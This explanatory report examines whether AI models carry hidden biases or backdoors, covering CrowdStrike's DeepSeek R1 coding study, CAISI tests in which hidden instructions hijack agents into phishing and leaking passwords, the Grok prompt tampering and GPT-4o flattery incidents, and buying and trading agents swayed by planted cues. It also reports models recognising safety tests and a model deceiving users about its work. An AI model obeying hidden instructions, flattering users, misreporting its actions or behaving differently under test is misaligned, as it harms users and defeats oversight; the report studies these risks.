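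CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause, but considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its models to write insecure code. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 to follow the party's values, and that R1 had learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, which then affected its code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in others. CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises them below the study, so it gains when customers worry about AI-written code. This makes its caution about sabotage more credible, but the "up to 50%" figure in its opening paragraphs slightly less credible.

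The *Post* had listed three possible explanations from a CrowdStrike executive and other experts. DeepSeek might be withholding or sabotaging help on government orders. The training data might contain worse code from places like Tibet, perhaps because less experienced programmers wrote it. Or the model might have learned that a region is rebellious and produced flawed code for it without being instructed to. A Slashdot reader proposed a more ordinary explanation, that any irrelevant detail makes the model's code worse. CrowdStrike could have tested this, since its list of additions included "based in the USA" and several well-known companies, but it gave no rates for those either.

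The details don't fit sabotage well. When CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code to process payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords or keys directly into the program, handled customers' data insecurely, and produced code that wasn't valid in the requested language, though a spy would want the program to run. Someone who only wanted to deny Tibetans help could have trained the model to refuse, and R1 did refuse 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong. The largest reported rise was also for Islamic State, which hardly any government supports and whose projects Western models won't help with at all.

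The refusals are better evidence of deliberate training. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In some cases, CrowdStrike found that it had drafted a full plan for the Falun Gong request, sometimes with code, and then replied that it couldn't help. There was no outside filter, so the refusal must come from the model's parameters. R1 learned to refuse through DeepSeek's training choices or from the data DeepSeek used. But users can see this censorship, and it doesn't show that anyone wanted the code R1 did write to be insecure.

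Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the *Post* that, before CrowdStrike's results, people had feared "largely without evidence" that a model might give some groups worse code. CrowdStrike's results provide some evidence of this behaviour, but they come from one company and the size of the effect is uncertain.

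### The US government's evaluations

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Some of its tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

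DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

CAISI is a less neutral tester than its name suggests. President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered these evaluations, and CAISI's announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This is no reason to doubt the measurements, but the hijacking result is weak evidence of a deliberate backdoor. An agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email will obey anyone's, including those of China's rivals. A government that wanted secret access would probably not choose a weakness that any criminal could use, and careless security training explains the result just as well.

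In CAISI's next evaluation, of Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the results depended heavily on the language of the test. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points CAISI tested, similar to R1-0528. The share was only 7% in English and still lower in Spanish and Arabic. An American company that tested Kimi only in English would have found little to worry about. The gap could come from deliberate censorship training in Chinese or from the state-scripted news that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese training data, and CAISI's scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

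CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) weakens the case for treating vulnerability to hijacking as a general problem with Chinese models. Z.ai is another Beijing company, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. For each situation, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and it hid these attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. In a second test, an automated system kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task, and CAISI describes the model as "potentially" more robust.

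CAISI's main published findings on these models do not include a deliberate backdoor, and the tests it describes were not designed to find one. The GLM-5.2 report assessed the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and its security tests were about hijacking. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring, it published results only on capability and cost. In July, a British and American test of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 measured how well the model could carry out cyberattacks (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But CAISI's duties include assessing "malign foreign influence" from foreign models, so it may have looked for backdoors without publishing the results.

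Chinese testers find weaknesses in Chinese models too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai's former name) in 2025. It rated nine medium risk and two high risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A state institute has no obvious reason to publicise weaknesses the state had planted, so most of the weaknesses it found are probably ordinary defects.

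### Models built on other models

A flaw or bias in a Chinese model can also spread under other names, because developers often train an open-weight model further and release the result as their own. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Many licences don't require a company to tell its customers which model its product is built on.

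Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company retrains and renames it. They work for Cisco, an American networking company, and VAIL, which identifies models from their behaviour. They studied Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker Nvidia, because Nvidia discloses that it built some of them on Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own models.

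Cisco's method compares the models' trained parameters, and VAIL's compares their responses to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in a large catalogue and counted how many were from the Qwen family.

| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of similar models, by parameters | Qwen share of similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
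| Nvidia's own models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from Nvidia's disclosures, but only on average. Even for the Nemotron models built on Qwen, more than 70% of the most similar models came from other families, so a result like this wouldn't show which model a single suspicious model was built on. Models can also be similar for other reasons. Nvidia's own models behaved somewhat like Qwen, perhaps because Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, but the study couldn't establish this.

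Chang and colleagues did not test whether harmful behaviour passes from a parent model to models derived from it, and rely instead on laboratory work, including the sleeper agents experiment. CrowdStrike's study offers a hint from real models. DeepSeek made its smaller version of R1 by training Llama, an American model, on R1's answers. CrowdStrike says the smaller model often had "even more extreme biases" than R1, though it gives no numbers. A company that checked only the origin of the parameters would have traced the smaller model to California and missed DeepSeek's part in training it.

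*Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, examined political answers given by models from ten companies, some Chinese and some that had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of official Chinese narratives. Versions of DeepSeek's models that developers had altered to remove censorship would answer forbidden questions, but the answers still followed the official line. Because the study was qualitative, it shows that the slant can persist after these changes but not how often it does.

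*Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes two ways in which Chinese AI could threaten the United States. In the first, the Chinese state uses AI systems itself, for example in cyberattacks or influence campaigns. In the second, other countries come to depend on widely used Chinese models, which gives China leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Most of what CrowdStrike and CAISI measured belongs to the second category. The models have flaws and biases, but foreigners adopt them anyway because they are cheap and good.

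A government can gain leverage over foreign users without altering a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated the use of Chinese models jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. It found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the vendor. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A government can openly threaten such restrictions, and coercion requires the target to know about the threat. The threat has limited force, though, because a firm can keep using the copy it has already downloaded and would lose access only to the next version.

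In its summary of the lineage study, Cisco distinguishes two risks. A model may have inherited a bias, which depends on its parameters and training, and a foreign company may be able to read the prompts, change the model or switch it off, which depends on who runs it. The label "Chinese model" doesn't separate these risks. A Qwen model on an American bank's own servers carries the first but hardly any of the second, while an American model that a Chinese company hosts could carry mainly the second.

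### What governments can demand

China's main rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023. Under Article 4.1, AI services must "adhere to core socialist values", and the rules prohibit content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. Vendors also have to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a German firm downloads and runs itself. But if the vendor trains one model for everyone, the German firm's copy includes whatever training the vendor did to comply.

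*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says DeepSeek's model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". "Covertly" is only partly accurate, because anyone can read the law, though a user who gets a slanted answer cannot tell that the law shaped it.

Secret tampering would more likely involve the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. The law doesn't mention AI models, and lawyers disagree about how much it can compel, but a vendor that received a request under it would find it very hard to refuse and could not tell its customers. There is no public case of Chinese intelligence using the law to have a model altered. American law can also compel technology companies to secretly help with surveillance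 of foreigners.

Chinese officials have similar suspicions about American products. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for advanced chips to report their location, but offered no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied there was one in any of its chips. The following month the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned the public that poisoned AI training data could, among other things, cause abnormal movements in share prices. Each government can point to the other's legal powers and motives, but neither has published proof of a backdoor planted in the other country's AI products.

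### From behaviour to intent

If R1 does write worse code for some customers, a company choosing a coding assistant can avoid the model or check its output without knowing why. Governments can also base procurement rules on behaviour alone. But accusing the Chinese state requires evidence of intent, which would have to come from inside the vendor, such as training data, earlier versions of the model, instructions to staff or a witness.

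A test that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret. CrowdStrike concedes that it looked for political biases partly because they were "easy to anticipate". A tester can guess that a Chinese model might react to the word "Tibet", but has no such obvious place to start when looking for a hidden commercial preference. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Chinese models went from almost never recognising that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it had been given was probably fictional.

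The evaluations also focused on code, security and politics, and did not test purchasing advice. CrowdStrike's basic design would work well for this. A tester could ask a model to choose between two bids, change only the supplier's nationality, and repeat the request a few thousand times with models from several countries.

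## How one vendor's change reaches every user: Grok, GPT-4o and AI buying agents

A vendor that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once. In spring 2025, changes to two chatbots, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made them behave so oddly that people noticed within hours or days. Nobody has linked either incident to a state. A slight change in which products a model recommends would be much harder to notice, and it would matter more as people let AI agents shop for them.

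### Grok's unrelated replies

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. Users of his social network, X, can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions for these replies at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The new instructions told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in replies about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics and got an answer on the political subject.

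xAI's statement gave no number of users affected. The best indication of scale comes from Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, who reported that Grok had replied to "dozens of posts" in this way. Many more people may have read the replies.

The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting its explanation late on 15 May.

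Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's claim that the change bypassed the company's existing review process. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI also began publishing Grok's instructions online, and that it had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident that February. If both explanations are true, the company's controls failed twice in about three months. Outsiders can check the published instructions for an obvious political order, but they have to trust that xAI is running the published version, and the instructions don't show preferences that Grok learned in training.

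### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its own failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

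At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The number of people affected was probably lower, since not all of them would have used GPT-4o in those few days.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an "early assessment", even though it knew exactly what it had changed. An outsider who noticed a shift in a model's behaviour would have far less information about the cause.

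OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and decided to go ahead. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics were good, and to announce even subtle updates. It has since applied a stricter standard at least once. In September 2026 it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before release, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That kind of deception is easier to test for than a slanted recommendation.

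### Why a slight shift might go unnoticed

Users who asked Grok about baseball and got an answer about South Africa could tell from a single reply that something was wrong. Grok's replies were also public, so other people could compare them. GPT-4o's flattery was strong enough to notice in individual conversations, but the problem took days to become clear, possibly in part because ChatGPT conversations are private.

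Suppose instead that a model normally recommends a certain seller to 20% of customers, and a hidden change raises this to 22%. Only one customer in fifty gets a different recommendation, and it is probably a reasonable one. These customers can't see what the model would have recommended without the change. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester would need about 6,500 recommendations from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

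People often miss much stronger steering. In the e-book experiment described earlier, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* also tested an assistant instructed to hide its persuasion. The instruction made the persuasion weaker, but about 41% of participants still chose a sponsored book, compared with 27% when the assistant only listed those books first. Fewer than 15% said they had noticed any bias.

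User ratings like those OpenAI relied on might not reveal this steering either, because the persuaded participants valued their books about as much as the other participants did.

### What buying agents choose

When an AI agent shops for someone, there isn't even a conversation in which the person might notice a sales pitch. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out how such agents choose. They showed each agent eight real Amazon listings on one page, told it to buy something suitable for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. They did this for eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines.

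The choice of model made a big difference to sellers. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a particular Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. Agents never bought some brands of stapler. All three models preferred products in the top row, but they favoured different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to a middle position in the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it.

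Labels mattered too. For a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time, Allouah and colleagues estimated these effects:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Sellers can exploit these tendencies without changing the model. When the researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description, that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, while one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

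In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market with agents on both sides. Agents for up to 100 customers searched among 300 restaurants or building contractors, asked the businesses' agents questions, and paid for an order. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. According to the paper, this gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the mildest case, though, where GPT-4.1 hired contractors, the first offer did only 4.5 times as well as the third.

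The Microsoft team also gave some businesses fake awards, fake reviews or descriptions containing hidden instructions for the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, but hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. The businesses and customers were synthetic, and nobody in the simulation learned from experience, so dishonest sellers and hasty buyers might fare worse in a real market.

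Newer experiments suggest that better models haven't solved the problem. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites. All 12 models preferred Walmart, ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

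These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the customer's requirements than the other, and the agent chose only one. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. Agents were also more likely to choose the same item when it carried a preferred site's name, so at least part of the preference was for the name itself.

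Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured sellers' influence on AI models in money. They offered models two equivalent products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. With each of six such additions, the models chose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The same method could put a price on a hidden preference for a company or country, though the experiment covered only headphones and coffee machines.

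### What changes when a vendor updates a model

Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished one while Allouah and colleagues were working. When they repeated part of their experiment with the same products, one Fitbit watch's share had fallen by 25.1 percentage points and a Kenmore washing machine's by 25.6. A different office lamp and a different toilet paper had become the most popular. The preview version had slightly favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while the finished version favoured those in the top row.

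Nothing suggests that Google intended any of this, but a change of that size in a widely used agent could still badly hurt a seller who had done nothing wrong. It could also hide deliberate manipulation, because a two-point shift would be small beside the ordinary effects of an update. Allouah and colleagues ran 200 trials per product category when they tested the rewritten descriptions. With that many trials, a 20% share has a margin of error of more than five points, so a similar test could easily miss a two-point shift.

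Updates don't always change a model's choices this much, and a model can stay stable until its vendor changes it. The researchers repeated their main experiment after about two months and found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Song and colleagues' results suggest changes can be bigger between generations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano tended to avoid Amazon and eBay, while the company's later GPT-5.6-Luna preferred both.

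A vendor's own interests may also influence recommendations. In the brand preference study discussed earlier, Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did, so models don't always favour their own vendor's products. The results don't show whether Anthropic intended the preference for Claude, which could come from training a model to know its own name.

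### How many people use buying agents

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that about a quarter of these users use Muse every day, which would be roughly 2.5 million people. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned an average purchase of more than $200, but it is unclear whether this covers everyone who shops with Muse.

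Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. This would give Meta a commercial reason to favour sellers who pay. If customers come to expect such steering, they may find it harder to recognise steering done for other reasons.

OpenAI launched its Dots agents in late September for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. On 2 December it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for large corporate customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The announcement gave no user numbers. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Plus subscribers in the United States can now also buy things inside ChatGPT, but have to approve each purchase. Approval protects better against an absurd purchase than against a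 slightly biased one, because a customer who sees a sensible product may not check the alternatives.

### What a two-point shift is worth

If one million agents each spend $100 on the same kind of product, they spend $100 million in total. Suppose one seller normally gets 20% of this, or $20 million. If a hidden change to the agents' shared model raises the seller's share to 22%, its revenue rises by $2 million, or 10%.

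The $2 million depends on every agent using the altered model, every agent shopping for something the seller offers, and every customer accepting the result. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time gives smaller amounts:

| Assumption | Sales moved |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | $2 million |
| A quarter of customers reject the altered choice and take the original one | $1.5 million |
| Half the agents use other models | $1 million |
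| Agents divide their spending evenly among 50 kinds of product, and the seller offers only one | $40,000 |

A government that wanted to help its exporters in general could avoid the last problem by favouring its country's suppliers in all 50 markets, which would again move $2 million in sales. But testers would then have 50 markets in which to find the bias. Moving $2 million in sales is also a poor return on a difficult secret operation, and the profit would be smaller still. The sums would be large only with far more users and spending. If 100 million agents each spent $1,000 a year, the same shift would move $2 billion a year.

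The two-point shift is an assumption. It is smaller than the average gain from rewriting a product description, so it isn't implausible for an influence on a buying agent. But nobody has shown that a preference planted in training would shift a commercial agent's purchases by that much.

The example also assumes that competitors do nothing. Allouah and colleagues' estimates of how agents respond to price suggest that a seller would have to cut its price by about 5% to 7% to get the same rise from 20% to 22%. Rivals who noticed falling sales could cut their prices and win customers back without knowing that someone had altered the model. The favoured seller could also run out of stock. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings responded to the agents' choices. Agents that shared a model agreed extremely closely on the first day,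 but whether the agreement lasted depended on how the market was organised. The $2 million is therefore best read as an estimate of the effect before anyone has had time to react.

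## False news and automated traders: the 2013 AP hoax and simulated AI markets

A hidden preference in a shopping agent might take months to affect a company's revenue, but share prices can change within seconds, partly because some traders use software that reacts to news before a person can check it. In April 2013 hackers posted one false report, and American share prices fell by almost 1% before recovering a few minutes later. Researchers have since used simulated markets to study how AI models respond to false news. Neither the hackers nor the researchers altered a model, so this evidence is about how similar reactions combine to move prices.

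### The White House hoax, minute by minute

On 23 April 2013 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, had nearly 2 million followers on Twitter. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that phishing attempts on AP's corporate network came before the hijacking of its Twitter account.

At 1:07 p.m. in New York, the hijacked AP account posted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, times the post at 1:07:50 and cites Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex, who found that the first high-speed trading firms reacted about 15 seconds later. Within three minutes, nearly all American markets had dropped. The Dow Jones index fell 143 points (about 1%), and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 14 points (about 0.9%). The oil price also fell, and traders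 moved money into US government bonds.

The Associated Press (2013) said in a statement at 1:12 p.m. that hackers had taken over its account and that the report was false. The White House press secretary told reporters that he had just been with the president, who was fine. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that users shared the false post about 4,000 times in the roughly 15 minutes before Twitter suspended the account. Share prices had already recovered by then, and KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets* (2013) notes that most indexes ended the day with a healthy gain.

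Reports differ on how long the S&P 500 took to fall and recover. Selyukh wrote in the Reuters report *Hackers send fake market-moving AP tweet on White House explosions* that it happened "all in about five seconds". Most other reports say it took a few minutes, which fits the rest of her account better.

The best-known figure is Reuters' estimate that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion. International Business Times explains that the figure comes from multiplying the index's 0.93% fall by its total value of about $14.6 trillion. This values every share at the lowest price, but most shareholders didn't trade and lost nothing. Those who sold near the bottom lost money, and whoever bought from them gained. Hunsader said that such brief crashes ruin nobody but cause "a lot of paper cuts".

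The hoax came nowhere near triggering the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, with further thresholds at 13% and 20%. The CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, described these rules in a 2013 consultation. A separate pause for individual shares was only just coming into use in the month of the hoax.

### Who sold

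The evidence is mixed on whether computers that read the tweet and sold caused the crash. Hunsader thought people probably made the first trades, because a program built to trade on news usually reacts within thousandths of a second, not 15 seconds. Programs that follow the market then joined the selling. By his account, a fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds.

Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, blamed the crash on a program that searched news for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". The programmers and traders he interviewed thought it might have belonged to a fairly small firm, whose selling then set off larger firms' programs. Some firms avoided the crash because their software looked for confirmation from other sources, found none, and stopped trading.

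Rogow and Hunsader disagree about who sold first, but both think automated traders made the fall worse by following it. Two weeks after the hoax, regulators had still not identified the firms that sold. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, a study of commentary on the event, points out that firms keep their trading programs secret, so it is hard to establish what caused the crash. The timing leaves little doubt that the false report moved prices. It is much less clear how much of the selling involved software that understood the report, and none of it involved anything like today's language models.

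### The Syrian Electronic Army and the Syrian state

The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Bashar al-Assad in Syria's civil war, claimed responsibility the same day. It had previously claimed attacks on NPR, the BBC and other news organisations. KQED reported that at least one other group claimed the hoax.

American prosecutors later backed the Syrian group's claim. In 2016 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* announced charges against Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar. Prosecutors alleged that the two hacked "in support of" the Syrian government and that a member of their group posted the false report. The announcement does not allege that the government ordered the hoax, paid for it or knew about it beforehand. It also accuses Dardar of extorting money from businesses for personal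 profit, which suggests he was not working only for the state.

Prosecutors replaced the complaint with an indictment in 2018, when both men were still at large, according to The Washington Times (2018). A third man, Peter Romar, had pleaded guilty to related crimes, but those concerned the extortion. Therefore, no court had tested the allegations about the AP account.

The motive is also uncertain. The 2016 charges against Agha and Dardar include staging a hoax about a terrorist attack, but not securities fraud or market manipulation. The hackers may have wanted to embarrass a news organisation and not expected share prices to fall. So although the hoax is good evidence that a false report can move a market, it is weak evidence that a state has tried to do so.

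### Why shared errors do not average out

In 2013, different firms' programs sold together because they reacted to the same report or the same falling prices. If many traders relied on similar AI models, they might also make the same mistakes about ordinary news. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much this matters.

They divide each agent's trading into two parts. Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100. Some of an agent's buying responds to the $20 gap and pushes the price towards the true value. The rest responds to other things, such as a recent trend, a news story or how much cash the agent has left. This second part can be sensible, but it is simplest to treat it as the agent's error.

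Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error, which measures how widely it varies around its average of zero. Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. To find the variance of the average error of N agents, add up the N separate variances, each equal to σ², and the N(N − 1) terms for pairs of agents, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the total by N² gives:

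**Variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²**

The first term shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows, because unrelated errors cancel out. The second term, which Ross and colleagues call a floor, doesn't contain N, so it stays the same however many agents there are.

In their experiment, one model's error had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. With eight agents, the 0.011 above the floor is divided by 8, which gives about 0.0014, so the total variance is about 0.0114. Eight independent agents would have had a variance of 0.0026.

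| Number of agents | Variance with correlated errors | Variance with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0 |

Since 0.021 is about twice 0.010, even a million of these agents would average out their errors no better than two independent agents.

The formula describes errors that average to zero over time. It doesn't cover a planted preference, like the one per cent tilt towards a supplier described earlier, which averaging would not reduce.

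### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Ross and colleagues estimated the correlation by giving seven models the same 64 trading situations, which differed in the gap between price and value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained, then compared what remained for each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' votes. Whether two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference to the correlation.

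If this is right, a market in which traders use several vendors' models may be less diverse than it looks. But the evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because each model appears in six of them. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and only seven took part in this test, so apparently only three pairs came from the same company, too few to rule out a vendor effect. Weaker models may also answer less consistently from one attempt to the next, and random variation lowers a measured correlation even when the underlying tendencies are alike.

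Evidence from outside finance supports this. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models that found roughly 60% agreement on wrong answers. Different vendors train their models on much of the same text, as the research on Chinese state media also suggested, so their mistakes are probably related.

### Good information and bad information

Similar traders don't necessarily make a market less stable. In their next experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a single stock over 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to $90 after two thirds. AI agents received an imprecise estimate of the value and traded alongside simulated participants who bought and sold at random. The researchers repeated each version five times, always with a single model playing all the AI agents.

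As AI agents replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between the price and the true value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but left the largest gap because it traded more cautiously. The agents' similarity helped here because they had sound information and all pushed the price toward the true value.

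The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the agents still kept the price closer to its true value than random traders did. When all eight pieces instead claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high, and only AI agents were trading, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

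With the generic commentary, all of the agents' orders pushed the price towards the true value. With the false commentary, only 68% of the Gemini model's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Adding more agents made things worse because they all had the same false commentary.

Much of this effect's size comes from how the researchers wrote the commentary. They also used it to instruct the agents to trade on the lower estimate, and the agents had no independent source to check it against. An agent that fully obeyed would have aimed for a price 25–30% too low, so a large error was almost certain once most agents obeyed. Real news stories rarely come with trading instructions, and it would be rarer still for eight to appear at once and all agree. The researchers also ran each version only three times. The experiment is better evidence that the models can be persuaded to abandon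 a sound estimate than of how much damage this would do in a real market.

### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested more realistic false news. They showed three newer models, each managing 300 shares in a company, a single unsourced headline saying that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

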